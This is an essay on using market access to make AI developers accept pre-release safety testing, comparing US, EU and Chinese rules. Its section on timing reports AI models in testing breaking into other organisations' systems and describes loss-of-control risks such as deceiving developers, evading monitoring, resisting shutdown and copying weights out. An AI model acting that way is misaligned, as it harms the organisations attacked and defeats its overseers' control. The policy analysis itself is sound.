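# National market access as leverage over AI developers, and its limits with foreign governments and non-market actors

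## What market-access leverage is, and whom it is meant to reach

Market-access leverage is the pressure a state exerts by letting companies sell in its territory only if they meet a condition. Regulators already apply it to cars, aircraft and medicines. For artificial intelligence, the condition under discussion is pre-release testing, in which a government body or government-approved outside tester examines a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its developer offers it to the public. The rule would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers in the United States and China build most of these, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), while the risks fall on every country the models reach.

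In its simplest form, the proposal is that no AI model may be sold in a country without a safety test. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025, comes close to this. Under the bill, a system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations could be deployed in interstate or foreign commerce only if its developer took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The developer would also have to hand over, on request, its code, its training data and the model's weights, which are the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer whose model did badly would receive a formal report on the risks but could still sell the model.

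Other proposals would make a model's sale depend on its test results. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American developer, proposes a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Testing by a qualified third party would be mandatory, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, contrasts this with a plan that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block anything. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, has the broadest scope of these proposals. Every sufficiently capable model, including Chinese ones, would have to pass tests before entering the American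 market and would have to leave it if later tests revealed a flaw.

The rule puts more pressure on a company if a government requires its model to pass a test, because the company may be unable to sell a model that fails. If the company only has to submit the model for testing, it gives up some time and some secrets. The White House has considered the stricter version. Its economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke in May 2026 of releasing models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). But the order President Trump signed the next month did not compel companies to share anything about their latest models, as Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

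### What the testers look for

Most of the American proposals focus on the same few dangers. Anthropic's detailed plan for legislators, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), lists four: offensive cyber operations, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development.

A cyber test measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly identified thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the administration's sudden interest in government review to that episode.

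How much a model raises the risk of biological weapons depends on what it adds to the information an attacker could find anyway. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte drafted for the U.S. Congress in July, counts only assistance that is not publicly available. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property.

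Loss of control is harder to define. The core case is a model that deceives its developers, evades their monitoring or resists shutdown. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also includes a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which, read literally, would cover many ordinary malfunctions.

Automated research, in which a model does the work of AI researchers, is on the list because it could bring the other dangers sooner, though the work itself harms nobody. One threshold Anthropic has used, quoted in Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), is the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company.

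The list varies between governments, so two that both require a "safety test" can be asking for quite different things. According to CSIS, European Union rules add societal harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. China also screens models before release, but Just Security describes that screening as a check on whether they comply with the state's controls on information.

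### Why the timing matters

Testing a model after release can still help if the developer keeps it on its own servers and customers use it over the internet, because the developer can switch off the service and stop the harm from outside users. An open-weight model cannot be recalled this way, because anyone can download its weights and run it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. From that day, users could copy the model, modify it and run it on their own machines, and a regulator that later found a problem could not retrieve the copies. Testing an open-weight model therefore does little unless it happens before the developer publishes the weights.

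A government also has more bargaining power before a model is released than after. Before release, the developer has an expensive product that earns nothing from the public, so permission to sell it is very valuable. After release, businesses have built the model into their work, and a government that withdraws it hurts its own citizens as well as the company. Anthropic reserves restrictions on models already in use for "extreme cases", which is probably realistic.

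"Before release" is still rather late in a model's life. A state could in principle step in at four stages: when a developer trains the model, when it uses the model internally (that is, without offering it to customers), when it offers the model to customers, and when it publishes the weights. Some developers never publish the weights, and others publish them without first offering the model to customers.

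*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes risks that a release test misses. Once training has produced a powerful model, thieves can steal the weights, and stopping further training does not remove that risk. During internal use, employees can misuse the model in secret, or the model can pursue goals nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. METR calls release tests likely necessary but insufficient, and recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

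Much of this was conjecture in 2025, but by the summer of 2026 there were cases. While OpenAI was testing one of its models, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its own models had reached the open internet and attacked the security systems of three organisations. Just Security reports that both companies found out only days or weeks later. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events in which agents took unsanctioned action, across ten evaluation runs. All of this happened during testing, so a ban on selling untested models would not have prevented it.

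Internal use can also last a long time. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and that a developer may never release a model.

### Where a sales condition takes hold

A market condition applies only to the last two stages, when a developer offers a model to customers or publishes its weights. A developer that keeps its model to itself falls outside the relevant legal definitions. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, including through open-source release. The *FRONTIER Act* defines it as making a model available to a third party, except when the third party gets access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The EU's AI Act defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available on the Union market.

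European market rules may also reach some internal use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models counts internal use as placing on the market when the model is used in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal use, argues that another phrase in the AI Act, "putting into service", refers to internal deployment. That phrase fits finished AI systems better than the models inside them, because the Act's clause on scope mentions models only in connection with placing on the market. Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover internal deployment unless the developer built and uses the system solely for scientific research and development, but still calls the question open. The research exception is important because automating AI research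 is the internal use that worries people most.

A state can also make market access depend on what a developer does before release. The EU's AI Act requires providers of covered models to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market. This gives a company reason to manage these risks during development, but only while it intends to sell in Europe.

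Other rules apply directly to the early stages, before any sale. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would extend the duty to take part in testing to anyone who takes steps to start a large training run of a system for commercial use. Companies obey such rules because the authorities can find them, fine them and take them to court, which is a different power from closing a market.

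### Three sources of power over a developer

Jurisdiction over domestic companies is the oldest and strongest form of leverage. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a study of data centres outside the United States, sets out the two legal principles behind it. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place within its borders or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and corporations even when they act abroad. Even with a legal claim, a government's ability to obtain data or restrict the use of computers depends on its means of enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements with other states. A government usually has the means to enforce its claim against a company whose offices, staff and bank accounts are in the country.

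A state can influence foreign companies by controlling permission to sell in its market. This requires customers the companies want and a legal or technical way to block their products, but no police powers abroad.

The remaining source of leverage is control of inputs, above all advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving the latest chips only to those who take part in a common regulatory scheme, and Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. A government can also withhold finished models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), when the United States cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, legal commentators saw it as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Unlike denying permission to sell, withholding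 an input can hurt a developer that has no customers, provided it needs the input.

The United States is one of the few countries that have frontier AI companies, a very large market and a strong hold on the chip supply. The twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, including the European Union, host no frontier developer, so each must govern models from companies "it cannot license or tax". Permission to sell is the main leverage these jurisdictions have left, and most have hardly used it. Only 22 percent of the provisions in the survey are binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

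### What exclusion would cost

Market-access leverage works through the fear of losing a market, so AI developers and users can be roughly ranked by how much they have to lose.

- A domestic company stands to lose its home customers, and it cannot escape the regulator by giving them up.
- A foreign exporter would forgo the revenue from one country and keep the rest, so its answer depends on how large that country looms in its sales.
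- A state-backed company faces the same loss, but its government can make good the money or forbid it to submit to a foreign test.
- A publisher of open weights may lose paying clients in the country, while copies of its model go on circulating from servers elsewhere.
- A self-funded laboratory, living on investors' or an owner's money, loses nothing until it has something to sell.
- A military programme builds for its own government and has no foreign sales to protect.
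- A criminal group takes whatever model it can download or steal and never applies for permission.

A military programme is a sovereign actor, meaning a government or a body acting for one. Self-funded laboratories and criminal groups are non-market actors, meaning they build or use AI without depending on sales in the regulated market. A publisher of open weights can be a market or a non-market actor, depending on whether it runs a business around the model or just gives it away.

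How a law is drafted can widen or narrow these gaps. The *FRONTIER Act* requires a published safety framework only from developers that, with their affiliates, have had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A laboratory with no revenue and no rich affiliate would be exempt however much it spent. Anthropic would instead cover a developer of sufficiently large models that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, which would include the same laboratory. Even then, the heaviest sanction, a ban on deployment, would have little effect on a laboratory with no plans to deploy. The state would have to rely on fines and reporting duties, which require jurisdiction over the laboratory. The *FRONTIER Act* would also leave out part of the government's own conduct, because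 its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.

The value of a testing rule therefore depends on whom market-access leverage can and cannot influence, and whether it can lead to agreement between countries. Just Security raises the possibility of such an agreement, suggesting a neutral international agency that China would help build and whose assessments all governments would accept. A company can join a testing scheme because it wants customers, but a government would need some other reason to accept the results.

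## Why a company accepts testing to keep a large market

When a country makes pre-release testing a condition of sale, a company with a new model can submit it for testing or stay out of that market. Exporters of many other goods have faced the same choice. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that a foreign producer has an incentive to meet a country's standard when access to its market is worth more than the cost of adjusting. Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European Union (EU) rules spread abroad as companies, and later governments, adopt them.

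For an AI model, the company complies when

V > T + D + E

where V is the profit it expects from that market over the model's commercial life, T is the cost of the tests, D is the profit it loses to delay, and E is the cost of the changes and disclosures the regulator requires.

In an invented example, a model sells for ten months before a newer one replaces it. The review lasts 30 days, the tests cost $25 million, and the changes and disclosures cost $40 million. If profit comes in evenly and the newer model arrives on the same date whatever the regulator does, the company loses one of its ten months of profit, so D is a tenth of V.

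| Expected profit (V) | Tests (T) | Delay (D) | Changes and disclosure (E) | Total cost | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600m | $25m | $60m | $40m | $125m | complies |
| $30m | $25m | $3m | $40m | $68m | leaves |
| $0 | $25m | $0 | $40m | $65m | ignores the rule |

With $600 million at stake, a company that accepts testing gives up $125 million and keeps $475 million. With $30 million at stake, accepting testing would leave it $38 million worse off than leaving the market. With nothing at stake, the threat of exclusion has no force. In this example, the company breaks even with about $72 million at stake.

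T and E are about the same in small and large countries, which puts small countries at a disadvantage. D grows with the market, so it cannot drive a company away by itself unless the review lasts as long as the model's commercial life. But combined with T and E, a slow review can make a company leave a medium-sized market. If V is $100 million, a 30-day review brings the total cost to $75 million and the company complies. If a shortage of testers extends the review to 150 days, the delay alone costs $50 million, the total rises to $115 million, and the company leaves.

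The company also has to consider that its model might fail the tests. Suppose it pays for the tests in advance and bears the other costs only if the regulator lets the model in. It would submit a model with a better than 5 percent chance of passing if $600 million were at stake, but would want better than even odds if only $100 million were.

V is harder to measure than the example suggests. It covers only the profit that depends on this permission, which may be a small part of what the company earns in the country. Many AI companies also make losses for years, as Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) point out in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. For such a company, V has to include the future value of its current customers, including what investors will pay for a business that has them.

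A company could also sell without complying. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3 percent is $600 million. If complying costs $125 million, as in the first row of the table, it costs less than the expected fine once the chance of the full fine exceeds about 21 percent. A fine based on global turnover can therefore deter a company more than the size of the local market would suggest, but only while the company sells there or has assets the authorities can seize.

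### Bradford's five conditions

Many countries can make foreign companies obey a rule within their borders, but few can change what those companies do everywhere else. Bradford gives five conditions for having that wider influence: a large market, the capacity to regulate, a preference for strict rules, targets that cannot move away, and products that are costly to split by region. AI models meet some of these conditions better than others.

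Siegmann and Anderljung estimated the EU's share of the world AI market in several ways. They took 15 percent, the EU's share of world output, as the minimum. Europe's share of AI spending in 2021 was about 20 percent, and the Commission's comparison with software put the EU's share at 22 percent. These estimates cover all kinds of AI, so they are only a rough guide to what a frontier developer earns in Europe.

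A company's decision also depends on what it can earn elsewhere. Bradford gives the example of an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. The directive had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold virtually no cars in the EU, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers with a strong presence there adapted. An AI developer with a large home market can more easily refuse a foreign test than one that depends on exports, although refusing would leave its foreign customers to any rival that complied.

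Revenue by region gives some idea of this dependence. Meta earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe, according to *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025). That gives it a strong reason to stay in Europe but a weaker reason to submit any one AI model for testing, because most of the money comes from advertising, which Meta could keep selling without the model. For companies whose revenue depends on their models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the regional share of revenue would be a closer guide to V.

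**Regulatory capacity.** A regulator needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. Bradford stresses the power to exclude, which the Commission now has for AI models. Expertise is harder to acquire. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung doubted whether the authorities enforcing the EU's draft AI Act would have enough skilled staff. In pre-release testing, a regulator with too few testers would miss dangers and keep companies waiting, which raises D.

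A company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the laxer ones too, so only the strictest rule changes its behaviour worldwide. If two countries are strict about different things, a company selling one version in both may end up meeting a combination stricter than either government intended. For example, if one country required a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons and the other required a test of whether it helps with cyberattacks, the model would have to pass both.

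However, companies do not always extend the strictest country's rules to other markets. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) observed that technology companies do not adopt China's more stringent rules on online speech because they prefer to be associated with the values behind Europe's rules. Companies would probably be more willing to extend a test for dangerous capabilities than a test of political content, since few customers want a model that helps people make weapons.

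Owners of capital can move it elsewhere if a state taxes it too heavily, but consumers mostly stay where they are, and a company that wants their money has to meet the rules that protect them. This is a reason to attach a testing rule to sales. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a law that also covered research and development to push research out of Europe. A developer that moved its laboratory would still have to follow a rule on sales to keep its European customers.

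Business customers are more mobile than households. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of a manufacturer that uses AI to manage its workers and could avoid the rules by producing abroad. They thought few companies would move an existing factory, but that the rules might influence where they built the next one. Software can also cross a border while its user stays put, most easily when anyone can download the model, as a later section explains.

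**Products that are costly to split.** Bradford uses the term "non-divisibility" for cases where a company cannot treat markets separately, or where doing so is too expensive. In the 2021 interview, she says this condition explains more than any other part of the theory. Sometimes the law prevents a split, as with mergers, because companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. In other cases the technology prevents it, or two versions would cost too much. AI models are a mixed case because some parts are very expensive to duplicate and others cost almost nothing.

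### One version or several

Siegmann and Anderljung treat this as a second decision, after the company has chosen to stay in the regulated market. By then it has paid the fixed cost of complying there, so that cost drops out of the comparison. In slightly simplified form, the company sells the compliant version everywhere if

R₁ − C₁ > R₂ − C₂ − F − K

The left side is the company's profit outside the regulated market if it sells the compliant version there, which equals revenue (R₁) minus the running cost of following the strict rule there (C₁). The right side is its profit there if it sells a separate version, which equals revenue (R₂) minus the running cost of meeting local rules (C₂), the fixed cost of meeting them (F), and the cost of building and maintaining a second product (K).

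Suppose, again with invented figures, that the compliant model refuses more requests and so earns $30 million less abroad, and that other compliance costs are the same whether the company sells one version or two. If a second model would cost $50 million to build and maintain, the company sells the compliant one everywhere. If engineers can instead switch off a filter by country for $1 million, it sells two versions.

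K depends mostly on how early in development the two versions must split. Siegmann and Anderljung call an early split "early forking". A rule about training data may force a company to train a second model, and training was already expensive in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million. A company can comply with a rule that chatbots identify themselves as machines just by showing a line of text to European users. Tesla made a late split of this kind when it reduced the functions of its Autopilot driving system in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Telling customers apart also costs little, since a company can usually identify their location from their internet addresses.

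Testing fits this framework fairly well because once a model has passed, the company can sell it in other countries without paying for the test again, so C₁ is close to zero. If the testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it with further training, the developer will probably release the fixed model everywhere. If the developer adds a filter instead, customers elsewhere may never get it. A government that wants its tests to protect people abroad therefore has some reason to prefer fixes to the model itself, though a filter may be quicker and work just as well at home.

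The delay is easier to confine to one country. If the company delays the launch everywhere, D includes a month of worldwide profit. It can avoid most of that loss by releasing the model in other countries first, but people there then use it for a month before the test is complete. A testing rule in one country can therefore improve the model that everyone eventually gets, but it may not prevent an untested release abroad.

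A company may offer a single version to protect its reputation, even where two would be cheap. Bradford mentions firms that cannot risk letting some customers think they are less well protected than Europeans. When an industry has few large companies, they can also more easily adopt the same policy, so that none is at a disadvantage. Siegmann and Anderljung cite the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which Google and Facebook applied worldwide. Frontier AI also has few large companies, but they race each other to release new models, which makes it difficult for them all to delay a release.

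### What has happened since the 2022 forecast

When the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that parts of it would probably change products outside Europe, especially those of large American companies with systems the proposal classed as "high-risk". Medical devices were one of the strongest cases, because manufacturers tend to make one product for the world and would have to repeat expensive studies if they changed it. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a much smaller effect outside Europe on AI for border control or credit scoring, where the buyers are governments or the markets are national.

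Their strongest cases have hardly been tested yet. In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the duties for free-standing high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to a report on a Korean news site (송, 2026, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*). The delay also shows that a preference for strict rules can weaken. A company that expects a postponement has less reason to redesign its products early.

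Rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal did not class as high-risk, went ahead instead. Siegmann and Anderljung thought European rules might spread through some of these models, depending on whether the final law covered them and whether compliance required changes to their training. The final law did cover them, and its obligations for these models began to apply in August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Four months of enforcement is too little to show whether it will lead developers to change their models worldwide.

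The forecast about cost is difficult to check for the same reason. Siegmann and Anderljung cited estimates that the rules would add 6 to 10 percent to investment in a high-risk system, or up to 17 percent according to a study for the Commission. The Korean report puts the burden at about €29,300 per system per year. That could matter to a start-up with several products but would be negligible for a frontier developer with hundreds of millions at stake, although testing a frontier model is a separate cost.

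They thought the Brussels effect was less likely to reach China because its dominant technology companies mostly did not operate abroad. That assumption is now outdated. Chinese developers offer models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, to users around the world, which gives foreign regulators some influence over the developers that want paying customers abroad.

### Companies that delay, withhold or refuse

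Siegmann and Anderljung also warned that developers might introduce products elsewhere first, or keep them out of the EU altogether. In the clearest recent case, Apple held back its new Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU in June 2026 and gave no date for its arrival. Stan (2026) reports in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple said EU regulators had rejected all its proposals for bringing the feature to those devices. Apple has an interest in blaming the regulators.

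The law was the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies can favour their own products. Although the case involved no safety test, it shows how a company can stay in a market and withhold only one product. Apple still sells iPhones in Europe, so V in this decision is just the extra profit that Siri AI would bring there. If complying means opening the iPhone further to competitors, E may be large and permanent.

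Apple behaved differently when the EU required a common charging port. It switched the iPhone to USB-C worldwide, starting with the iPhone 15. Leaving Europe would have meant giving up all its iPhone sales there, and a separate European phone would have been a nuisance to manufacture. An AI feature is easier to withhold from a market of the same size, because Apple can switch it off by region and still sell the phone.

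Privacy law can slow AI products too. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports a study that found this for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Together with Apple's decision, this finding makes the threat of delay believable. Neither case shows how a developer would react to a 30-day safety review, which would probably interfere less with its business than a law about personal data or competition.

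A product can also arrive late for reasons that have little to do with local rules. In September 2026, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) described one such delay. The United States had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models that June, so a later European launch need not reflect a developer's judgement of European regulation. Counting late launches as an effect of European rules therefore requires checking who caused each delay.

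In the best-known refusal, Meta declined in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they follow the AI Act. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, note that the code is voluntary and does not replace the law. Meta could therefore refuse to sign without leaving Europe, though it still had to meet its legal obligations another way. The refusal shows that a company will turn down a commitment when it can keep the market without it. Meta would have faced a much harder choice if the EU had made signing a condition of sale.

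Meta has made large changes where the law did bind it. Mei and Broyde describe how it rebuilt its data systems to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, adding consent mechanisms and keeping less data. It has still been liable for more than €2.5 billion in GDPR fines, including a record €1.2 billion in 2023. So a company may stay in a valuable market for years, complying with much of a law while breaking parts of it.

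### Objections

A company may comply only on paper. It could give the testers too little time or access, or meet a requirement for human oversight by employing someone who approves whatever the model recommends. The inequality helps to explain this serious problem, since superficial compliance lowers T and E without lowering V. A regulator can respond by checking the model again after release and fining companies that misled it. However, closer checks cost the company more, and a small country that insists on them may lose the product. A country with a very large market can demand more before that happens.

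Companies may also rearrange their business so that the rule no longer covers them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision", meaning conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and describes three forms of it under the AI Act. A company can place its product outside the law's scope, for example by adding a human reviewer and arguing that the system is no longer autonomous. It can claim an exemption, such as the one for scientific research. Or it can move the product into a category with lighter duties.

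There are precedents in other industries for avoiding regulation. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that fell outside the rules. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act itself, which was still new in 2025, so their list is mainly a prediction. Still, a company has a clear incentive to restructure if it can do so for less than T + D + E and keep its customers.

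Lawmakers can make this harder by basing a rule's scope on where people use a product. The AI Act does this in part, because it can apply to a foreign company when someone in the EU uses its system's output. Customers can close some of the remaining gaps. Okoro and Radeljić give the example of a credit score produced in Lagos or Nairobi for a European lender. Even if it is unclear whether the law applies to the supplier, the lender may demand test results, audit rights and warranties in the contract because it has its own obligations. The supplier then has to provide the evidence or lose the client. This works best for products sold to businesses, because consumers do not negotiate audit clauses.

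Restructuring is probably also harder for a frontier developer than for a small software company. The developer has to offer its model to many Europeans to earn a large profit in Europe, so it cannot easily claim to be outside the European market. It has more room to argue about details, such as whether an updated model counts as new and needs another test.

Mei and Broyde object to the Brussels effect on different grounds. They argue that Bradford treats the spread of European rules as proof that those rules are just, when companies obey them mainly because disobedience is expensive. They add that European ideas about privacy and autonomy come from a particular political tradition, and that other societies may have good reasons to choose differently.

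In the 2014 article, Bradford largely agrees with Mei and Broyde about motives. She says that foreign companies would often prefer another rule but adjust because staying out of the EU market would cost them more, and she expressly leaves aside whether strict standards are desirable. She also rejects the charge of "regulatory imperialism" because the EU's influence abroad is, in her view, mostly a by-product of building its own internal market. In the 2021 interview, she gives more weight to values, arguing that companies and foreign governments follow the EU partly because they see it as a legitimate regulator. Mei and Broyde's criticism has more force against that later argument.

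A company's decision to submit a model for testing shows that the market is worth more to it than the burden of testing. It does not show that the test detects anything dangerous, and a government could use the same pressure to enforce censorship. The case for a testing rule therefore has to rest on the quality of the tests and the authority of the legislature that passed it. That legislature answers to its own citizens, but people abroad may receive a model shaped by its decisions without having had any say in them. Their own governments can require something different if their markets are large enough for a developer to care about.

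## What the United States, the European Union and China require before release

The United States, the European Union and China are three of the largest markets for AI. Powerful models are examined in all three around the time of release, but only China requires official permission to launch. In the United States, government testers examine the models that developers choose to submit. The EU requires developers to examine their own models and reserves the right to check. China's internet regulator tests chatbots itself before allowing their release to the public, mostly looking for forbidden content.

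### American testing by agreement

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. No law requires developers to have their models tested by CAISI, which works through agreements with individual companies. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

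CAISI looks for capabilities that matter to national security. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. Testers learn little about a model's hacking skill if it refuses every request, and attackers sometimes get around the safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run in classified settings, where evaluators can presumably compare a model's answers with secret information.

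The developer decides what to do after the tests. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no penalty for a model that does badly. The arrangement is also easy to change. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities without a vote in Congress.

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a second route on June 2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The order therefore wouldn't cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon, though CAISI could still test it. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government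 access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together.

The law firm Fenwick's guide *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public launch usually comes after those partners have had their turn, so the whole delay can exceed 30 days. An earlier proposal would have allowed 90 days for the government's part alone. Trump called off signing one version in May because it might hinder America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

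The order sets no penalty for a bad result or for not taking part. It also bars any interpretation of its section on frontier models that would authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Officials presented it as a collaboration with American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Neither the order nor the CAISI agreements would stop a Chinese developer from selling an untested model in the United States.

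### The powers behind a voluntary review

The ban on licensing limits only what officials can do under that one section. The order's general provisions preserve every agency's existing legal powers, including export controls, which forbid the supply of a technology to foreign countries or persons or require a license for it. The Commerce Department can impose a license requirement by writing to a single company about a single product. The law firm HSF Kramer expects more of these letters when new models come out, and doubts that companies will feel free to skip the review.

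The firm was referring to two recent cases. Anthropic had given the government a preview of its new model and worked with officials on the risks, but the Commerce Department still cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models ten days after the order. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations.

The government also has influence as a significant customer of many of these developers. It had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how officials could use its technology. That dispute did not concern pre-release testing, but a company deciding whether to refuse a review would probably take it into account.

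*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a new Senate bill to license AI models as a formal version of what the administration already does. That is nearly true for OpenAI and Anthropic, but a licence normally has published conditions, and a company that meets them can expect to sell its product. Anthropic cooperated and still temporarily lost access to its foreign customers. If cooperation gives so little protection, the threat of export controls is a weaker reason to cooperate than it seems.

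These powers also depend on a company's ties to the United States. Export controls affect models supplied from there, and purchasing pressure affects companies that want federal contracts. Both have little effect on a Chinese developer that serves American customers from its own computers, though the United States can restrict its supply of American chips.

In the autumn the administration turned to voluntary commitments. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised stronger internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House says AI labs will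 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are now due to hire the auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work without testing its next model.

The binding rules in the United States come from the states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) discusses the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois also requires independent audits. None of the three states requires developers to get official approval before release.

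### Proposals for a binding American rule

Amodei says Anthropic backed transparency laws while AI's dangers were still hypothetical, because rules written too early might create useless work and miss the real risks. He now calls for compulsory testing, partly because he thinks the cyber capabilities of Mythos showed that legislators know enough to require tests for particular dangers. The tests would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A public agency could run them, or the government could authorise and inspect private testers.

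Under this plan, the government could block a model only because of the four risks on Anthropic's list, and the plan includes protections against political favouritism. Without these limits, an official who can hold back a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars could use that power to punish a critic. The plan makes no exception for foreign developers, but the government could not reverse the release of an open-weight model.

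In the same week as the executive order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). A licensed private organisation would audit large developers twice a year, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A company could release a model between audits, so this is not quite pre-release testing. The draft would also override state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate had rejected a broader override in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

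The part of the draft about frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced on July 23. Every developer large enough to have to publish a safety framework would need a yearly outside audit of whether it follows the framework. "Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would each also have to retain a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether, with the company's precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

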